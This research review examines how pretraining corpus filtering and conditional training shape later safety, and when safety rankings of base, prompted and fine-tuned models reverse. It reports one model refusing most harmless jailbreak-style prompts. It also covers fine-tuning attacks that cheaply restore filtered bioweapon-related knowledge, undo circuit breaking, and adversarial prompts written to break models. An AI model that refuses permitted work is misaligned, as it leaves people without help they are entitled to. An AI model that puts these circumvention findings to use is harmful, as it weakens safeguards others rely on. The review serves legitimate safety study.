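# How Pretraining Data Choices Change Later Alignability, and When Safety Rankings of Base, Prompted and Fine-Tuned Models Disagree

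## Training stages, safety tests and what a rank reversal is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The corpus affects both how the model behaves before that later training and how much the later training achieves. These effects can conflict. In one experiment, toxic text in the corpus made the untreated model more toxic but also made its toxicity easier to suppress. Which corpus looks safer can therefore depend on the test.

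### How a model is made

In pretraining, the model outputs a probability for every possible token at each position in the corpus. An optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimizing the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This objective is the same for harmful and harmless text.

The Allen Institute for AI releases the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) of its Olmo models, so their training is unusually easy to follow. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the team pretrained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens, merged two parallel midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, then trained the merged model on 100 billion tokens of a mix rich in long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, mostly on 1,024 GPUs.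 Post-training took the other nine days, and much of that time was used for repeated runs and evaluation.

Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialized data such as code, mathematics and instructions. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, usually falls to nearly zero during this stage. In Olmo 3, about 6 percent of the midtraining tokens came from two instruction datasets. So a "base model", meaning a pretrained model that has not yet had dedicated instruction or safety training, may already have seen many requests paired with answers.

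Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on example conversations with the same next-token loss, but only the assistant's tokens count, as in the OLMo 2 training setup that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of responses to one prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In its basic form it minimizes

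−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from π₀. SFT supplies only answers to imitate. DPO also moves probability away from a particular bad answer. To build such pairs for their Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and kept the best as preferred and the worst as rejected.

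Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the OLMo 2 setup, the scorer is a program that checks mathematics and instruction following. The reward therefore doesn't measure safety, but the updates can still change how safely the model behaves.

### Comparing corpora with small models

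No developer can afford to pretrain a full-size model on every candidate corpus. Instead, developers usually train one small model per corpus, with the same architecture and settings, and use the corpus that gives the best results for the large run. Comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the effect of the data, because the models also differ in optimizer and design.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which of two pretraining corpora will give better results in a larger model. They pretrained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. For about 80 percent of corpus pairs, the corpus that scored better at 150 million parameters also scored better at 1 billion. The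 scores came from ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, some of which were hard to predict at any small size. None of the tests measured safety, so the 80 percent figure does not carry over to safety rankings.

The Olmo 3 team also checked whether an advantage survives post-training. It trained a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, compared it with one trained on web text alone, and put the promising datasets into full midtraining mixes. It then ran the resulting checkpoints through SFT and tested them again. The team was mainly concerned with mathematics, code and knowledge, but the same check makes sense for safety.

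### Alignability and safety probes

Alignability is how much a fixed alignment method improves a model's behavior, and how much it reduces the model's abilities. If s(M) is the safety score of checkpoint M, and T(M) is the same checkpoint after the method is applied, the improvement is s(T(M)) − s(M). A model that starts with a low score has more room to improve, so it can gain a lot and still score poorly. A fair comparison therefore reports both the improvement and the final score.

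A safety probe is any fixed procedure that gives a checkpoint a safety score. It consists of a treatment (possibly none), a set of prompts, sampling rules and a grader. The treatments fall into three families.

Researchers can sample from the base model directly, by giving it the start of a sentence and grading the continuation. This takes little compute and involves few choices, but a base model often continues a question with more questions, so its output is weak evidence about how a future assistant will behave. They can instead prompt or steer the model with an instruction, a few worked examples or changes to its internal activations, without changing its parameters. This measures how easily the behavior changes. Or they can fine-tune every checkpoint with the same short recipe and test the results. This comes closest to what users will encounter, but it takes the most compute, and a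 different recipe might produce a different ranking.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) applied all three to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave it non-toxic sentence openings, drew 25 continuations of each, and measured the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. That share was 48 percent for the untreated model and 23 percent after further training on non-toxic documents. It was 17 percent with PPLM, a steering method that shifts the hidden activations along gradients from a toxicity classifier. However, PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 continuations per opening, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one, so its lead over further training is less certain than it looks.

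### What the scores measure, and what they miss

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Gehman and colleagues scored models' continuations of these prompts with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They reported two summaries. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. Both depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations, so they are poor measures of how toxic a typical one is. If each continuation of a prompt independently has a 2.6 percent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 48 percent.

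The prompts matter as much as the summary. CTRL, a model that takes a tag for the kind of text to write, produced clearly less toxic text than the other models when the researchers gave it only its Wikipedia tag. When they prompted it with non-toxic openings from web text, its toxicity probability was 44 percent, only slightly below GPT-2's.

The toxicity classifier's scores correlated with the researchers' own judgments at 0.83 on 100 human-written documents, but at only 0.65 on 100 GPT-2 outputs. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering its versions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts in 2023, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard, 24 models changed rank although none of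 the models had changed, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Perspective is known to wrongly flag African-American English and harmless mentions of gay identity as toxic. They also describe a circularity that directly affects comparisons of corpora. If a developer filters a corpus with Perspective and then grades the model with Perspective, the model gets credit for the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes.

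The service's last day is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can use the service to rescore old outputs or to compare a new model with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which remain useful as a reference but can't be used to score new text. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions and so reflects the notion of toxicity in that data.

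In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried another toxicity classifier, built for modern web text, on old books and newspapers. It was oversensitive to capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army", so a model pretrained on such texts could get a worse safety score because of its style.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers hostility expressed without swearwords. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2 percent of them contain no profanity or slurs. GPT-3 generated the statements, which were intended for training and testing classifiers. Developers now also use the set to test models. In the Olmo 3 version, each prompt lists ten toxic sentences, and a classifier grades what the model adds. Every Olmo 3 checkpoint from SFT onward scored at least 99.9 out of 100, so the test cannot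 rank those checkpoints. It still separates some other developers' models, since OpenThinker3 7B scored 97.4 and OR Nemotron 7B scored 86.4 in the same comparison.

The usual measure for assistants is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. Refusal rate is the share the model declines. The two add up to 100 percent only if every response is either a refusal or harmful, and a weak model often produces neither, for example when it rambles. Scoring differs even on a single benchmark. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) classifies each response as either refusal or harmful compliance, while *Safety for Whom?* (2026) runs two classifiers on each response, one for unsafe content and one for refusal. StrongREJECT, another benchmark, also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, which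 separates usable answers from empty ones.

A model that refuses everything would score well on all of these measures, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines. The common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, but it can miss some over-refusal. Ettinger and colleagues tested K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). The model refused 99.6 percent of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7 percent of the harmless prompts written in the same style. Its XSTest accuracy, which covers both safe and unsafe prompts, was still 87.9 percent.

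### Rank reversal

Let s_P(A) be the score that probe P gives checkpoint A, with higher scores meaning safer, so toxicity and attack success rate are negated. Probes P and Q reverse the ranking of A and B when s_P(A) − s_P(B) and s_Q(A) − s_Q(B) have opposite signs and each difference is larger in magnitude than the noise in its probe.

The Olmo 3 results contain a rank reversal, though between training stages rather than between corpora. From SFT to DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score on HarmBench rose from 87.7 to 94.3, but its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 80.9 to 72.5 percent. The DPO checkpoint is therefore safer than the SFT checkpoint on HarmBench but less safe on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak drop may be partly due to the model becoming less inclined to refuse in general, since it also answered more of the harmless jailbreak-style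 prompts (96.4 percent, up from 88.1).

With more than two checkpoints, a rank correlation summarizes the comparison as a number between −1 (opposite orders) and 1 (the same order). Here are three invented checkpoints under two probes.

| Checkpoint | Corpus | Toxicity probability, raw sampling | Safety rank | Attack success rate after short SFT | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic text removed | 0.20 | 1 | 30% | 3 |
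| B | unfiltered | 0.35 | 2 | 18% | 1 |
| C | toxic text added | 0.50 | 3 | 27% | 2 |

Checkpoints A, B and C form three pairs. A is safer than B and C under raw sampling but less safe than both on the fine-tuned test, so A–B and A–C change order. B is safer than C on both tests. Kendall's correlation, τ, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here τ = (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33. Without ties, τ is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one, so the 80 percent agreement that Magnusson and colleagues found corresponds to a τ of about 0.6.

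Spearman's correlation uses the distance d that each checkpoint moves between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A moves two places and B and C move one each, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so A's fall from first to last counts for more in ρ than in Kendall's measure.

Both calculations treat every difference as real, but the 3-point gap between A and C may be due to chance. If each corpus has three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the standard error of a difference between two averages is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. With so few seeds, a gap must be roughly 4.5 points to pass the conventional 95 percent threshold. The 12-point gap between A and B passes, so that pair is still a reversal, assuming the raw-sampling gaps are also well above noise. The order of A and C is undecided. If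 that pair counts as a tie, one agreement and one reversal remain, and τ moves from −0.33 to 0.

The threshold matters because noise alone can produce reversals. If two checkpoints are equally safe and the errors of the two probes are independent, each probe orders them at random, and the probes disagree half the time. Without it, a study with many near-ties would report many reversals caused only by noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends comparing a benchmark's spread across models with its noise before relying on it in small experiments.

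Repeating the test on one checkpoint measures only the randomness of sampling. Measuring the variation between training runs requires pretraining again with a new seed. On capability tests, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between such runs at 1 billion parameters. The choice of prompts also adds error. With the 320 prompts in the Olmo 3 version of HarmBench, a score near 90 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 7-billion-parameter model's 6.6-point HarmBench gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model shows the same pattern, but its HarmBench gain of 3.4 points is too small to count as one of the two differences needed for a reversal.

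## Filtering out toxic text and dangerous knowledge

The simplest way to change a corpus is to delete part of it. A classifier scores each document, and the developer drops everything above a chosen threshold. Filtering out toxic text makes the base model less toxic but also somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity. Filtering has worked better against technical knowledge, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered model lacks the knowledge, and in one experiment it could still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject.

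### Toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed early evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers, code and court filings.

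The researchers scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter. For C4, they also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. For both corpora, they tried a word-list filter that removed any document containing a word from a public list of obscenities.

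They measured toxic generation on the base models, with no fine-tuning. On RealToxicityPrompts, they recorded toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. For a second set of prompts that mentioned gender, race or religion, they drew 50 continuations per prompt and recorded the average share that was toxic.

For toxicity identification, by contrast, each model was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on labeled examples from one dataset and then classified that dataset's test examples. The datasets were Social Bias Frames (offensive stereotypes), DynaHate (hate speech, with two test sets), and ToxiGen. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

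These are the results for C4. The last two columns give the percentage change from the unfiltered corpus, averaged over three generation scores and four identification scores.

| Version of C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic generation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +15.6 | +1.4 |
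| Unfiltered | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Word list | 79% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −25.6 | −1.8 |

If better identification counts as safer, the generation and identification tests rank the corpora in almost exactly opposite orders. Among the seven versions of C4 left after excluding the word-list filter, the tests rank 20 of the 21 pairs in opposite orders and the remaining pair is tied on generation, so Kendall's τ is about −0.95. The Pile shows the same pattern more weakly. At a threshold of 0.3, toxic generation fell by 31 percent and identification by 2.7 percent.

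Some of the identification differences may be noise. Longpre and colleagues trained one model per corpus, so they could not measure the variation between training runs. They also report two different sets of scores for unfiltered C4. Its Social Bias Frames score is 91.2 in one set and 93.1 in the other, although the averages over all four test sets are within about 0.1 points of each other. A change of −0.7 or −0.9 could therefore be due to chance. The 5.2 percent drop at the strictest threshold is harder to attribute to chance, but most of it comes from the two DynaHate scores, which fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points. The other two scores fell by less than 2 points each.

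Perspective both filtered the corpora and scored the generated text, which probably makes the generation results look better than they are. This circularity is a limited problem because the identification tests did not use Perspective, and the researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile without using a toxicity filter. Removing books, which make up 6.9 percent of the Pile, reduced toxic generation by 6.2 percent and identification by 1.3 percent. Removing an equally large set of web pages linked from Reddit reduced them by 5.2 and 1.5 percent.

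The opposite rankings don't show that fine-tuning changes which corpus is safer, because the two tests differ in the task as well as in whether the model was fine-tuned. The model continues text in one test and labels it in the other, and a model that labels toxic comments accurately may also write them. Longpre and colleagues didn't train any model to avoid toxic text, so their experiment doesn't measure alignability. They nevertheless advised developers to prioritize toxicity identification during pretraining, because instruction tuning and steering can reduce toxic generation later. That advice assumes that a model that recognizes toxicity well is easier to detoxify, which they didn't test. They also suspected, but didn't test, that their fine-tuned results would carry over to prompted models.

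### Quality filters

Most developers also filter for quality, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. Longpre and colleagues used the classifier Google built for PaLM and GLaM, which gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-quality documents from C4 increased toxic generation by 7 to 11 percent, depending on the threshold. Identification improved by 1.1 to 1.8 percent at the three stricter thresholds and fell by 0.1 percent at the mildest. According to the caption of the results table, identification fell, but the main text and most of the numbers in the table show a rise. Removing the highest-quality documents instead increased toxic generation by 9.7 percent and reduced identification by 0.9 percent.

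The losses under toxicity filtering are unlikely to come only from a smaller, less varied corpus. All filtering shrinks the corpus, but identification improved even when the strictest quality filter removed more than half of C4.

The rise in toxic generation is harder to explain. Books score well on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than the Pile's other sources, so a filter that favors book-like text may keep more of both. This can't fully explain the rise, since removing the highest-quality text also increased toxicity. The increase may also be smaller than it looks. The largest figure, 11 percent, is an average of three changes of about 1, 7 and 26 percent. The 26 percent change comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the toxicity-filter comparison,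 unfiltered C4 scored 3.9 percent on the same prompts. Using that comparison's baseline scores would lower the average increase to about 6 percent.

### Stricter filters and lost coverage

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 much more aggressively in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered at Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. Their copy of C4 had already been through a word-list filter, which is probably one reason a threshold of 0.2 removed less text than a threshold of 0.3 did for Longpre and colleagues.

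The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44 percent without the Perspective filter to 28, 20 and 17 percent with increasingly strict versions of it. On toxic prompts, the share fell from 87 to 41 percent with the strictest filter. The researchers got better results with much less compute by having the model trained on the full corpus write up to four continuations and using a separate classifier to pick a clean one. This lowered the two figures to 5 and 31 percent.

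Welbl and colleagues also tested combinations, so their results allow a check for rank reversals.

| Treatment | Full C4, non-toxic prompts | Strictest filter, non-toxic prompts | Full C4, toxic prompts | Strictest filter, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sampling | 44% | 17% | 87% | 41% |
| Steering with PPLM | 25% | 9% | 76% | 37% |
| Choosing among outputs | 5% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

The filtered corpus looks safer under every treatment, so the safety ranking does not reverse. On non-toxic prompts, steering reduced toxicity by 19 points for the model trained on the full corpus and by only 8 points for the one trained on the filtered corpus, but the filtered model was less toxic before steering. The relative reductions were similar, at 43 and 47 percent.

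However, filtering may weaken the signal that steering relies on. The toxicity classifier that guides PPLM is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With the strictest filter, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Strict filtering also made the model worse at language modeling. The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted held-out text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on the full corpus. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

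Filtering did the most damage on text by and about minority groups. The model trained on the full corpus predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering increased the prediction error more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the error rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, which were already easier for the model to predict. Perspective's known errors are a likely cause, because a filter that wrongly flags harmless text about a group removes much of the text from which the model could have learned about that group.

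The same errors distort the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues had human annotators rate the continuations, and their ratings also showed that filtering reduced toxicity overall. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay".

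Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, Perspective is about to close, and neither team turned its models into assistants or trained them to refuse requests. Researchers now often use filtered corpora as a baseline for other methods, such as writing an assistant's values into pretraining documents.

### Removing dual-use biology

The case for filtering is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that know little about biological threats and are hard to teach about them. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. The team, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion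 tokens.

Their filter first checks each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without going through the classifier. The rest go to a classifier that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which is 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in midtraining. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removes 5.0 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The filtered models repeated some documents so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

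The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others. On this version, the filtered models scored near chance, with no visible loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

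The team then fine-tuned the models on the biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training methods. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking had looked safer than filtering on the multiple-choice version of the test, so fine-tuning reversed the ranking.

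Filtering does not help when the dangerous information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, then gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking interfered with reading the answer from the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no defense held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could also read it without the model. A company that keeps its model private could even benefit from this limitation by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

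The models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment does not test refusals. They were also weak by current standards, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio.

### The cost of restoring the knowledge

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defenses, but running them costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that getting this text is the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

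Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest filtered models became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, so filtering offered little protection against anyone who had the data.

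Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that recovery can take even less fine-tuning. They removed medical text from the pretraining corpora of models with up to 1 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly 20 billion in pretraining. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions is easier than answering questions about biology, since a model can improve its predictions partly by picking up the style of medical papers.

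Their own method uses the removed text instead of discarding it. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making that text less likely. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model but did worse on biology questions.

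### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

A developer may want a model that lacks dangerous knowledge to refuse questions about it rather than make up an answer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether this is possible, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

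Deleting whole documents wastes useful text, because a page about farming may contain just one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens. They used a larger model's internal features to help label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens throughout the corpus. One variant, loss masking, keeps the marked tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. The other, token removal, replaces them with a placeholder.

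Token removal was far more effective than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Token removal also makes the knowledge harder to restore, although the advantage may be modest. Glarou and Jaggi found that, at 1 billion parameters, undoing token removal took about 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering.

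For the refusal test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions in one sentence and to give normal answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets, and repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, because the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse questions about the missing subject, but how well it does so depends heavily on the filtering method.

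Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training is easy here because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. They tested this with linear probes, which separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the probes did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A developer who removes all medical text therefore can't expect the model to learn to discuss one branch of medicine and refuse another.

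This limits what the refusal test shows, because refusing a whole subject is easier than helping a biology student while turning away someone who wants to make a pathogen, as a real assistant must. The three seeds also cover only the refusal training, so they do not show how much the result would vary between pretraining runs.

### Why knowledge differs from tone

O'Brien and colleagues attacked another team's models, which were pretrained on web text filtered for toxicity, and found that the filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. To explain why their own filtering worked better, they argue that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes almost the only source. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from all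 kinds of ordinary text.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that filtering out medical text leaves medical terms unfamiliar to the model, and this unfamiliarity alone helps it identify the subject. Toxicity filtering doesn't provide this clue because the words in insults also appear in harmless sentences. The model has seen the words, but not used as insults, and it needs examples of both uses to tell them apart.

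Together, the two explanations suggest why filtering can help in one case and backfire in the other. Recognizing a question about growing a virus takes only a rough idea of the topic, while answering it takes many specific facts, so a filter can remove those facts and still leave the model able to recognize the topic. But knowing what makes a remark demeaning is most of what it takes to write one, so a strict toxicity filter is likely to weaken both abilities, as it did for Longpre and colleagues. Such a filter could even leave a model less safe. In a later experiment on rewriting harmful text, training only on safe text produced the least safe base model.

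This account is plausible but not settled. None of these teams removed both kinds of text from the same corpus and then gave the models the same tests. The measured losses in recognizing toxicity were mostly small, and the filtered models in Welbl and colleagues' experiment stayed less toxic under steering. The distinction is also unclear in practice, because answering a harmful request usually involves both knowledge and a willingness to help. Filtering biology text removes the knowledge but not the willingness, so the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered readily once the missing facts were in the prompt.

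## Pretraining with human feedback, and whether its effects last

Filtering deletes unwanted text, so the model has less chance to learn what that text looks like. A developer can instead keep the text and use a score for each sentence to teach the model not to imitate it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways to use these scores. Models trained with the best method produced far less unwanted text than ordinarily pretrained models, and less than models that received the feedback only late in training. However, the reduction depends on a label at the start of the prompt, and the researchers did not test whether the advantage survives instruction or safety training.

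### Five ways to use the scores

All the models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The "human feedback" came from automatic scorers, some of them trained on human judgments. There were three tasks:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence from the Pile was toxic.
- **Personal information.** A detector called Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names in text from the Pile.
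- **Code style.** An automatic checker counted violations of PEP 8, the standard style guide for Python, in files from GitHub.

The score R of a segment (a sentence or a line of code) is the negative of its toxicity probability or of its number of violations per character, so higher is better. The five objectives differ in how they treat low-scoring text.

| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text |
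|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average score and repeat the rest to fill the token budget |
| Conditional training | Keep it, with a "bad" label in front of each low-scoring segment |
| Unlikelihood training | Keep it, but train the model to make its tokens less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Keep it, but multiply each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so that it counts for less |
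| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but weight by how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

Conditional training worked best overall. It uses the ordinary pretraining objective on a labeled document, so it maximizes

log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where xⁱ is the i-th segment and the label cⁱ is "good" if R(xⁱ) is at or above a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. Take an invented document that reads "The library opens at nine. Only an idiot would go there." The model trains on "good: The library opens at nine. bad: Only an idiot would go there." It still learns to predict the insult, but only after the "bad" label. To generate text, the researchers start with "good" and, for toxicity and personal information, set the probability of both labels to zero so that the model can't switch.

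In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tried a coarser version. While training GPT-2 further, they put a single "toxic" or "nontoxic" label at the start of each document in a random sample. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each segment worked substantially better.

### Results with and without adversarial prompts

The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt, except that conditionally trained models were given the "good" label. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a drop of 92 percent. Conditional training also scored best on personal information, but filtering did better on code style. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models clearly less capable. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little on the other two tasks.

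The researchers mainly measured abilities by the distance between each model's output distribution and that of GPT-3 (or a related code model). By this measure, filtering reduced abilities more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Conditional training offered the best trade-off for toxicity, and no method beat it on both measures at once on the other two tasks. It slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test, but did worse at writing working Python programs.

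These scores are circular in the same way as filtering and grading with Perspective, because the same scorers labeled the training data and graded the samples. The personal-information detector is also crude. It counts any mention of a person, place or organization, so a model can improve its score by avoiding proper names.

For the adversarial test, the researchers used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write prompts likely to make the target model fail. They scored each prompt by the target model's responses, showed InstructGPT some of the most effective prompts as examples, and asked for more. After ten rounds, average scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower with conditional training than with ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Scores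 for every method were still getting worse in the tenth round.

The single most damaging prompts give a less favorable picture.

| Average score on the worst prompt shown | Ordinary pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

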